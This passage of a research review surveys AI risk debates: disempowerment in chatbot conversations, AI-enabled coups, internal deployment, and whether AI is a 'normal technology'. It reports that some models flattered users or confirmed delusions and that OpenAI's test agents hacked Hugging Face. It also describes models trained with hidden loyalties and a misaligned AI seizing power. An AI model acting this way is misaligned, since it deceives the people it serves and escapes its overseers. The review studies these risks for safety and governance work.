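Campaigners have adopted some of the language. The Future of Life Institute warns that AI could leave most people "economically irrelevant and politically impotent" while a few companies or a single group hold power. But when it describes a future with no human in charge, it describes uncontrolled superintelligences rapidly taking over existing systems. This resembles the habit Kulveit complained of, although the institute may simply think a fast takeover is more likely.

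### Anthropic's study of real conversations

The most substantial follow-up study came from an AI company. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote the original paper.

The study examined individuals instead of institutions. Under its definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs about reality less accurate, leads them to make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or leads them to act against their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered.

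A chat record rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation has severe potential for distorting reality if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot. It has severe potential for distorting action if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. The researchers saw only summaries of groups of similar conversations.

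The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, the company's own account of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but AI companies serve so many people that the total can still be large. Sharma and colleagues calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

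In some conversations, the harm seemed to have happened already. About 1 in 2,100 showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In about 1 in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had written, which they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

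Users usually asked Claude to tell them what to do or to write the message for them, and Claude did so. They approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average, although approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values. The higher approval supports a claim made in the gradual disempowerment argument and in Davidson's version of it, that competition may reward products that weaken people's judgement if companies train and sell AI according to what pleases people in the moment.

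The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic does not know why. Different people may have begun to leave ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

The ratings are uncertain. Claude judged its own family of models, and Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale, since "mild", "moderate" and "severe" would all count as agreeing with a human rating of "moderate".

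These results are even further from showing a loss of control over economies and states. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two could be connected through teams of people and AI, which may outcompete people working alone before AI replaces workers altogether. The teams' output may drift from what their human members value. In their example, a resident who cares about a forest asks AI to write a comment for a public consultation on clearing it. If the comment misstates the resident's view, officials receive the wrong message. Thousands of such comments could distort the decision, but the study did not measure whether this happens. It also did not measure tax revenue, company decisions or the other signs of institutional drift that the 2025 paper proposed tracking.

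### Does this answer the charge of neglect?

By 2026, AI safety researchers were no longer ignoring gradual disempowerment. Interest in it grew in the same months that automated AI research became more prominent, and a company that was automating its own research published the largest study. That counts against the simplest form of crowding out, in which work on one risk shrinks as work on another expands.

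There was still little follow-up work, and most of it came from people who had made the original argument. It was strongest where data were easiest to get. Anthropic can analyse its own chat records within weeks, but measuring who really makes decisions in a government or a large firm would take years and require that institution's cooperation.

Duvenaud himself has given a reason for the imbalance other than crowding out. He calls gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready", meaning that it has fewer projects ready to fund, and he thinks work on the danger of an AI system turning on its makers is still underfunded. If he is right, moving money away from takeover research would do little good until someone had worked out what to spend it on.

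## Did the focus on automated AI research produce work on power concentration?

Some researchers began to study seizures of power because they expected AI to automate AI research. Tom Davidson is the clearest case. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the podcast host Filan (2025) described Davidson's work as focused on takeoff speeds and, more recently, on people using AI to stage a coup. Davidson thought gradual disempowerment was less worrying than a coup.

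Three works from March and April 2025 start from the prospect of AI doing AI research and treat people seizing power as a separate danger from loss of control. They are the strongest counterexample to crowding out, because interest in automated AI research seems to have led to work on power concentration.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Anyone who wants to overthrow a government today needs many soldiers, officials and police to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or warn someone. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI able to do this work would remove the need for their cooperation, so a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. Kulveit and colleagues worried about the same loss of human bargaining power, but in a coup someone exploits it deliberately.

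Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors.

| Risk factor | How it could lead to a coup | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person | Rules on how governments and armies may use AI |
| Hidden loyalties | Someone at an AI company secretly trains a model to serve them. It passes security tests, the army adopts it, and it later acts for its secret master | Audits for hidden loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several suppliers |
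| Exclusive access | A few people control abilities in hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design that nobody else can match | Sharing advanced systems with several independent groups |

Automated research makes exclusive access more dangerous because it can turn a short lead into a long one. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI starts making research four times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace. With a speed-up of 25 times, that would be 12.5 years of progress. The lead would shrink if the leader ran out of improvements to find, or if the rival stole the model.

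Automation could also help a hidden loyalty spread. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) mentions an employee who tampers with training data or tests so that a flaw survives from one generation of models to the next. Every later model would then stay loyal to that employee. If AI systems were doing most of the work, fewer colleagues would be able to notice.

Preventing a coup could also make an AI takeover less likely. One participant in an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power with few people to check it, and a misaligned system could take power for itself instead. The same participant noted that a successful coup would be mildly reassuring about alignment, since the AI would have given control of the country to the person who asked for it.

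But the proposed protections can conflict with measures against misuse. For example, limiting Astra's advanced cyber functions to a few testers made them harder for criminals to use, but it also concentrated a powerful ability among fewer people. Releasing everything to everyone would solve the concentration problem but make misuse worse. A compromise would be to give access to several trusted organisations that don't answer to the same person, so that each could detect abuse by the others.

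### Why a company might keep its best AI to itself

*AI Behind Closed Doors* is about internal deployment, which gives a company's own staff access to abilities that outsiders may not know exist. Most of its authors worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The paper predicted that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first and might never release some of them.

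They gave two commercial reasons for keeping a model internal. AI researchers are a company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their job may earn more by building the next model than by serving customers. A company may also want to keep a strong model away from competitors, who could use it to catch up. This matters most if the first company to build AGI can expect to win nearly the whole market.

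Stix and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence available in early 2025 was thin. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a system that generates speech, in late 2022 and made it publicly available in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. But OpenAI spent part of the Voice Engine delay on safety research, so these delays don't show that companies were hiding models to gain an advantage.

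Companies have kept selling very capable models since then, including GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the argument, a company would most want to keep a model like this for itself because of its ability at AI research. The milder prediction that staff will get the best models first has held up better than the prediction that customers will stop getting them.

Even a short period of internal use could matter if research moves fast enough. Stix and colleagues give an example in which better algorithms normally cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. They suppose that an AI system "triples" this progress, so the computing needed falls to a ninth each year. That equals two successive cuts to a third, so the company makes a normal year's progress in six months.

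Their example is more modest than it sounds, because tripling the yearly improvement factor from 3 to 9 makes research only twice as fast. If research were three times as fast, the computing needed would fall to a twenty-seventh each year, and a normal year's progress would take four months. Neither figure includes the further speed-up from using each improved model to work on the next.

Outsiders might not notice any of this. Governments can watch for large chip purchases, new data centres and rising electricity use, but if the gains came almost entirely from better software, the company could make them on computers it already had. Outsiders would also see no sign of a new model's abilities if only the company could use it.

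Stix and colleagues describe two ways in which this could threaten a democracy. In one, governments come to depend on a company's AI for military and other strategic work, and the company gains influence that voters never gave it, without anyone planning to take power. In the other, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of the next model. They may start with harmless projects and gradually turn to personal aims, using the model to write propaganda, exploit people's psychological weaknesses and plan complicated schemes. They might not need helpers or leave a paper trail, as ordinary corporate abusers usually do.

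### Who would check the people in charge?

Stix and colleagues propose that companies test and approve models before employees use them, as well as before customers do. A team of technical and governance staff would run the tests, set technical limits and write a report. A separate board would then decide whether the company could use the model internally and, if so, who could use it and for what.

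Access would narrow as models became more capable. A security research team might get full access while the sales team got little or none. The company could require two people to approve sensitive actions, as the military does with nuclear weapons. It could also limit how much critical code a model writes without review, and prevent any employee from running a large, unmonitored training job. Stix and colleagues also suggest "coup evaluations", which would test whether a model could help someone seize power and whether it would be inclined to do so.

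The board would need real independence to stop a chief executive. Stix and colleagues prefer outside experts to employees, but admit that even an external board's strength depends on its authority and protection from dismissal. They point to OpenAI, whose board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

For the most powerful systems, they suggest that government officials could sit on the board. They also want companies to tell selected agencies about a model's abilities and safeguards before using it internally, and to prepare emergency plans with governments. These measures would make a secret plot inside a company harder. They would be less useful against a head of government who wanted to stage a coup, and who could learn from the disclosures which systems to take over. Reporting to a legislature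 and a court as well as the executive would reduce that danger.

The plan relied on companies to adopt it voluntarily. Nine months later, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) found that most legal duties still began only when a company released a system to outsiders. It also pointed out that public criticism, which often pushes companies to fix released products, cannot lead to fixes in a system the public has never seen.

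The safety review that OpenAI now requires before employees can use a model resembles part of the proposal. There is no evidence that *AI Behind Closed Doors* prompted the change, and the break-in at Hugging Face is a more obvious cause. The review also does little to restrain OpenAI's leaders, because the company runs it.

### Can later AI solve the other problems?

In the broadest of the three works, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) object to the view, common among others who expect an intelligence explosion, that everything depends on alignment. On that view, people lose control forever if alignment fails, and if it succeeds, they can ask a superintelligence to solve any remaining problems.

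Their case for preparing more broadly begins with an estimate of how fast technology could advance. They calculate that the number of AI systems companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because efficiency improves tenfold and computing power grows 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

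They think a 10,000-fold increase in research effort over ten years would fit a century of technological progress into that decade, even allowing for some slow physical experiments. Their cautious projection is a ten-billion-fold increase. The actual increase could be a million times smaller than that and still reach the target, so the argument is fairly robust to errors in the growth rates. It is more vulnerable to the possibility that experiments slow research much more than the estimate allows, or that AI never fully substitutes for human researchers.

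People would still think and negotiate at their usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* groups the resulting problems and opportunities under these headings:

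- AI takeover.
- Highly destructive technologies, such as engineered pathogens and swarms of tiny armed drones.
- Concentration of power, through loyal automated armies, coups, extreme wealth or a lasting technological lead.
- Value lock-in, where a group makes its views almost impossible for later generations to change.
- AI agents and digital minds, including whether AI systems can suffer and what rights they should have.
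- Space, including who may claim resources beyond Earth.
- New competitive pressures, which may reward reckless countries and companies, or lead people to hand over control little by little.
- Damage to public reasoning, for instance from extremely persuasive AI.
- Abundance, and whether most people get a share of it.
- Unknown problems that nobody has thought of yet.

Müller and Spielkamp criticised this list for leaving out environmental damage. The subject has no heading of its own, but MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss it in the section on destructive technologies. They warn of intense resource extraction and irreversible harm to nature, and calculate that a vast expansion of fusion power could heat the Earth by tens of degrees through waste heat alone. Their example still supports part of Müller and Spielkamp's complaint, because it concerns a future industrial boom, not the water and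 electricity that data centres use now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. For example, if AI will soon be much better at finding drugs, spending more now to find them by hand may achieve little. But they give several reasons why other work can't wait.

A human coup is their most important example of a problem that could arrive before AI is good enough to solve it. They expect a coup to become possible before an AI takeover, because a plot is easier when powerful people are willing to help. If the coup succeeded, the plotters would control the later superintelligence, so nobody else could ask it to restore democracy.

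Other opportunities may close early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on using outer space by about 2027. The last major one had barely changed in nearly 60 years, so a poor agreement now could still be in force during an intelligence explosion.

Institutions and treaties also take years to create, and a superintelligence could not necessarily make the people involved agree any faster. And a rule for sharing power is easier to accept while nobody knows who will have the most. Once one country is clearly ahead, its leaders have much less reason to sign.

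MacAskill and Moorhouse add that early work can affect how AI helps people later. Governments could remove rules that needlessly prevent officials from using advanced AI, and developers could build tools that improve forecasts and negotiations. Keeping data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries would make it harder for one group to control them all.

This is a serious criticism of planning that considers only alignment, and it comes from people who think an intelligence explosion is likely. But they also write that takeover is "much more neglected than it should be", and they leave it mostly to other writers because those writers have already covered it well. They also note that research on AI governance had never been only about misalignment. Their complaint is that too few people work on the whole set of problems, not that one problem took people from the others.

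MacAskill made a similar complaint a year later, in an interview that Wiblin recorded in February 2026. He called the character of AI models, meaning their personality and their tendencies in difficult situations, one of the most important and most neglected influences on how the arrival of superintelligence goes. Millions of people already discuss politics and personal problems with AI, while a handful of employees decide how it should behave. He also worried about rarer events, such as a constitutional crisis or an attempt to seize power. A model that refused to help with such an attempt would restore some of the protection lost when AI replaces soldiers who could disobey.

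A model that refuses to help with an illegal seizure of power needs some way to tell it from a lawful order, and plotters will probably claim to be defending the constitution. Someone at the company also has to write the rules the model follows. If the company's leaders are the plotters, they may be able to train the model to stop refusing, so a model's character cannot replace outside audits.

The work has continued, but the same few authors keep appearing. Forethought's page *William MacAskill* lists an article on AI character that he wrote with Davidson and another on practical projects that he wrote with Moorhouse, both from March 2026. All three have worked at Forethought. Evidence of wider interest would need to come from research at other institutions.

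### Power without an intelligence explosion

Concern about automated research may also have narrowed the study of power, judging by the three works. They deal mainly with how someone could gain control during very rapid progress, but much of the power that AI gives to companies and governments doesn't depend on progress being that fast.

Market concentration is one example. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if workers earn a shrinking share of income, most of the gains will go to people who own land and capital. Stix and colleagues worry that a few companies with millions of AI workers could outcompete human businesses in almost any industry. A competition regulator has more immediate questions, such as whether a few companies control the chips and cloud computing that smaller developers need, and whether exclusive contracts keep those developers out. Higher prices and fewer choices would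 harm customers even if AI stopped improving.

MacAskill and Moorhouse treat surveillance similarly. They note that governments already use AI to analyse video, but their main concern is that better surveillance and lie detection could make an authoritarian regime permanent. They add that surveillance could catch terrorists and people plotting a coup. A protester whom the police identify from a street camera may lose their job or go to prison long before permanent rule becomes a concern. Protecting that person requires limits on what the police may collect and a court willing to enforce those limits.

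A fairer reading is that these researchers chose to study what an intelligence explosion would add to older problems such as monopolies and surveillance. Competition lawyers and civil liberties groups already work on those problems and know far more about them than most AI safety researchers do, so leaving the subjects to them is a reasonable division of labour. The focus on automated AI research would count as crowding out that work only if these researchers or their funders would otherwise have supported it.

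Most of the ideas in *AI-Enabled Coups* would still be useful if AI progress is slow. A president with a loyal robot army would be dangerous whether engineers took two years or thirty to build it. The risk from hidden loyalties requires only a model that the army trusts and a dishonest person who helped train it. The risk from exclusive access to advanced AI depends much more on speed, because a slow takeoff gives competitors time to catch up and outsiders time to notice.

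Companies have been slower than researchers to act on power concentration, and none of the five safety frameworks compared earlier has a separate threshold for it. A coup evaluation would be a practical first step. Testers could ask today's models to help an executive hide a project from the board, or to help a minister keep governing after losing an election, and record whether the models refuse.

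## What follows if AI is a normal technology?

The case for putting automated AI research first rests on the assumption that faster progress inside a few companies would soon change the world outside them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They use "normal" to mean that people can stay in control of AI with familiar tools such as regulation, auditing and careful engineering, not that its effects will be minor.

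### From a better model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Researchers find better methods, which make models more capable. Companies turn those models into products. Early adopters try the products and learn what they are good for. Finally, organisations rebuild their work around the technology, a stage Narayanan calls adaptation. He expects it to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software engineering.

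The main example in "AI as Normal Technology" is the electrification of factories. Before electricity, one big steam engine drove all the machines in a factory through gears and belts. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electric generator, left everything else alone and gained little. The gains came when they realised they could send power wherever they needed it, and so could arrange the building around a production line. They also had to change how they hired, trained and managed workers. This took about 40 years.

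Narayanan and Kapoor see signs that AI is spreading slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

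They conclude that AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use, so the speed of research is "not directly relevant" to how AI affects society. A company could do its research ten times as fast and still have to wait for hospitals, courts and factories to change.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that automation would speed up research that much. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but most leading models still rely on the transformer, a design that has dominated for most of the past decade. They cite an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas are less likely to break through in fields that publish more papers. Millions of automated researchers might make that problem worse.

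### How the priorities change

If AI spreads slowly, governments have time to learn from accidents and fix their causes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policy to centre on resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Examples include early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, more technical staff in government, and support for a free press.

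Narayanan and Kapoor would move most defences against misuse away from the model. Someone who wants to trick a company's employees can ask an AI model for a persuasive email, and the model can't distinguish a request for marketing from one for fraud. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on the purchase of dangerous materials and equipment. This approach would help with the misuse of downloadable models, which company safeguards can't prevent.

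Some policies are useful whether or not a superintelligence is coming, but others help in one case and do harm in the other.

| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If a superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, transparency and whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
| Open models and more competition | Spreads defensive tools and weakens monopolies | Makes a dangerous system harder to control |
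| Limits on who may build powerful AI | Concentrates power and makes everyone depend on a few systems | Leaves governments with fewer developers to watch |

The table follows Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, disputes that reasoning in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It denies wanting to ban open models while leaving large companies alone, and argues that rules for the largest developers could reduce both the concentration of power and the danger from misaligned AI. Some rules might do both, but an expensive licence, for instance, would favour the companies already ahead.

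Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero and that more research could settle the question. They consider inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press far more important if AI is a normal technology. Many critics who focus on present harms would agree with this ranking, but Narayanan and Kapoor base it on a forecast about how technology spreads.

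The AI Futures Project objects that people often have to act before they know whether a danger is real. Its example is early March 2020, when some commentators considered a global pandemic too speculative to worry about because it required unproven assumptions. The team admits that it picked a case in which the worriers were right. Its better argument is that Narayanan and Kapoor are inconsistent, because they take AI's risk to social trust seriously even though nobody has a precise model of that either.

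The two sides also disagree about which risks get the most attention. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities, and that surprisingly little is known about how attackers use AI. The AI Futures Project replied that papers on subjects such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment at major AI conferences by at least ten to one. If that is right, misalignment did not dominate AI research as a whole. But bias research does not cover how attackers use AI, so the gap Narayanan and Kapoor described could still exist.

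### Narayanan's position in 2026

Narayanan qualified the argument in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026. In the transcript, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He also says that he takes the companies' plans seriously and that recursive self-improvement is achievable in the laboratory. The 2025 essay had given recursive self-improvement only a few lines.

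But he distinguishes recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, and argues that none of them guarantees any of the others.

Narayanan finds the term recursive self-improvement too vague to be very useful. A company could claim it after an AI system had automatically tested many small changes to a model's design and kept the ones that worked, which software has done for years. The company could also claim it after replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose ideas improve AI. Narayanan expects early self-improvement to be closer to the first case. A computer can easily check whether a change makes a model faster or cheaper, but nobody has a good automatic test of creativity.

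He argues that existing models could already transform the economy, and that the obstacles are poor reliability, regulation, and knowledge that professionals have never written down. Even a superintelligent system would have limits. For example, it would still need to test a new drug on people, often thousands of them over 10 to 15 years.

The drug example applies better to benefits than to harms. A company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, so slow trials would delay a cure for cancer. They wouldn't delay a cyberattack, because an attacker doesn't need anyone's approval.

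Narayanan and Kapoor accepted in an earlier post that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By their own account, then, progress in automated AI research is one of the best tests of whether their priorities are right, so people who share their view have good reason to want it measured.

### Capability and reliability

Narayanan's team investigated why people use AI at work much less than they could, judging by its test scores. The most common concern among users was reliability. Two agents can each complete 70% of their tasks but differ in how predictably they fail. One might succeed at the same 70% every time, so a company can safely hand over those tasks. The other might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, so it would complete a given task ten times in a row only about 3% of the time. Most tests would give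 both agents the same score.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates reliability from capability and divides it into these parts:

- Consistency: whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness: whether it copes when those conditions change.
- Predictability: whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail.
- Safety: how much damage its failures do.

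Narayanan's team combined 10 to 12 measures of these qualities and applied them to models that three leading companies released over about 24 months. Capability rose sharply on the two benchmarks used, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

This helps explain why a hospital or bank might hesitate to let an agent work alone, but it is weaker evidence that AI research will stay slow. A researcher can run an unreliable agent many times and keep one good result, as long as good results are easy to identify. Narayanan himself says unpredictability can be useful when a person and an AI system work together on something creative. The size of the gain is also hard to interpret, because a rise from 80% to 90% would be ten points but would halve the number of failures.

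### Can agents answer an open research question?

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, offers a more direct test. Most tests of automated research give an agent a score to improve, such as how fast a small model trains. This one examines how agents perform when success is less clearly defined.

The team found two research groups that had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public, so an agent could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model built for tables of data is given data unlike what it was designed for. For each paper, the team gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the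 results as conference reviewers would.

They rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other scored 1.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, except for one software fault that the team had to repair. They reviewed earlier work, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the ones the human researchers had started with.

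The two agents then gave up on their ideas too quickly. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours after small tests, and spent most of its remaining time writing a paper arguing that the thing it had been asked to find did not exist. Other AI systems reviewed the work and pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

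Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents. The model used better data but otherwise failed in much the same way. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left.

Two research questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The team discloses that some of its core members were already known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent. It could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the result is already a little old. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI answered "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research.

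The experiment is good evidence that these agents could not replace a research team, but weaker evidence about whether they could speed one up. A person who noticed after five hours that the agent had stopped exploring could have sent it back to work, and the agent would still have saved that person weeks of engineering. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much AI progress depends on open questions and how much comes from improving well-defined scores. If most of it comes from improving scores, research could accelerate a great deal even while agents lack good judgement.

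### Is research where the value lies?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make a separate argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They expect AI to create more economic value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy than through scientific research. They are responding to AI leaders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expect many of AI's greatest benefits to come through such research.

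Part of their case is an estimate that research and development has contributed only about 20% of the growth in labour productivity (output per hour worked). If productivity grows by 2% a year, research would then supply 0.4 percentage points of that. If AI doubled research's contribution and changed nothing else, growth would rise to just 2.4%.

They also think that research is harder to automate than it looks. Besides reasoning well, a researcher has to pursue goals independently, work with many kinds of information and keep track of a long project. By the time AI can do all of that, they argue, it will be able to do most other jobs too, and automating those jobs will be worth far more than automating research.

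This view differs from thinking AI is a normal technology. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, which he notes most people would consider aggressive. If he and Barnett are right, mass job losses would come at about the same time as full automation of research, or even earlier, rather than afterward, so governments could not wait until after an intelligence explosion to address them.

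Their argument is much less useful for ranking dangers, because economic value doesn't measure harm. A model that finds flaws in software might add little to national income and still enable a disastrous attack. The historical figure also comes from a period when research effort grew slowly, so it can't show what would happen if that effort suddenly grew a thousandfold.

### Why slow adoption may not be enough

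The AI Futures Project's main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the most cautious institutions don't determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures include anyone who uses AI at all, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure hours of use. Both sides can be right, since a doctor might consult a chatbot for only two minutes a day but change a patient's treatment as a result.

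AI companies matter most to this argument. They face little regulation of their internal work, know the technology better than anyone, and can use a new model as soon as it is trained. Anthropic, for example, already has Claude write most of its code. The 40 years that factories took to adapt to electricity are therefore a poor guide to how long AI companies would take to adapt to AI.

Narayanan could answer that a laboratory can't learn everything on its own. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to collect experience on real roads, and only as fast as safety allowed. He and Kapoor expect the same of many other skills. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers can drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice. If AI systems learned as efficiently as people, they would need far less experience outside the laboratory. This is one of the most important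 disagreements between the two sides, and neither has strong evidence about how efficiently future systems will learn.

A second problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that severe harm may not require wide adoption, since one person with a dangerous model could be enough. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were still being tested (Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter, "OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face"). That is hard to reconcile with the view that risk comes mainly from deployment. But OpenAI turned to remedies such as better isolation and monitoring, which are ordinary engineering of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

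In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the pseudonymous blogger oliviahelens accepts that institutions may change slowly but argues that this is a fact about institutions, not AI. She also questions the comparison with electricity, because earlier inventions gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, whereas AI can do some of the thinking. Her examples include an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and AlphaFold, which raised the accuracy of protein structure prediction from about 40% to about 90%.

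These results count against the 2025 essay's claim that there are relatively few real-world mental tasks at which AI could far outperform people, as it does in chess. Narayanan and Kapoor's reason was that human performance in many areas is already close to the best possible. The mathematics results are less of a problem for Narayanan's 2026 position, because mathematicians can check a proof and he expects AI to keep improving at tasks with checkable answers.

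Finding software flaws is also checkable, because an attack either works or it doesn't. GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities fit this pattern. So the distinction between checkable and uncheckable tasks may be right and still offer little comfort, since cyberattacks are checkable.

One of the essay's predictions remains unresolved. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the 2026 donation experiment, AI outperformed professional canvassers, which comes close to refuting this prediction. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such tests in 2025, because people often give to charity willingly.

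### What both sides would do

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. Two months later they published a list of agreements with three members of the *AI 2027* team. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) trace the list, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, to a workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

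Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* authors that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if anyone builds and deploys it within the next decade, the world will not be normal at all. The *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival, while Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it any time soon.

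The statement in Asterisk magazine supports these policies:

- Fund research on alignment, but treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and prepare other ways to control it.
- Keep today's AI from running critical systems on its own, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions.
- Require leading developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors test their models, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
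- Build enough expertise in government to follow what the industry is doing.
- Help useful AI products spread through the economy, partly so that defenders can use them against cyberattacks and other threats.
- Watch for a secret intelligence explosion, and make sure that information about rapid gains in capability reaches the public quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor supported the last item even though they expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to prevent such an explosion. Watching for one takes much less work than reorganising a field around it, so people who think an explosion is unlikely can still agree to watch for it.

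The agreement offers less on the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor rank highest. It has no policies on inequality, job losses, surveillance or the free press, although their essay calls for governments to strengthen the press and the labour market whatever happens with AI. The five authors listed what they could all support, so these gaps don't prove that any of them opposed such measures. But a government that adopted only the shared list would mostly supervise AI developers, and would still have to decide how much to spend on everything else.

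## Which risks do laws and public appeals put first?

Governments have mostly used separate laws to supervise AI developers and to prevent everyday harm. In 2026, people inside the AI companies began to campaign for control over the pace of automated AI research, which few of those laws address directly.

### What the laws cover

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) covers more risks than any of the company safety frameworks. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter must always assess four "systemic risks":

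- Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Cyberattacks.
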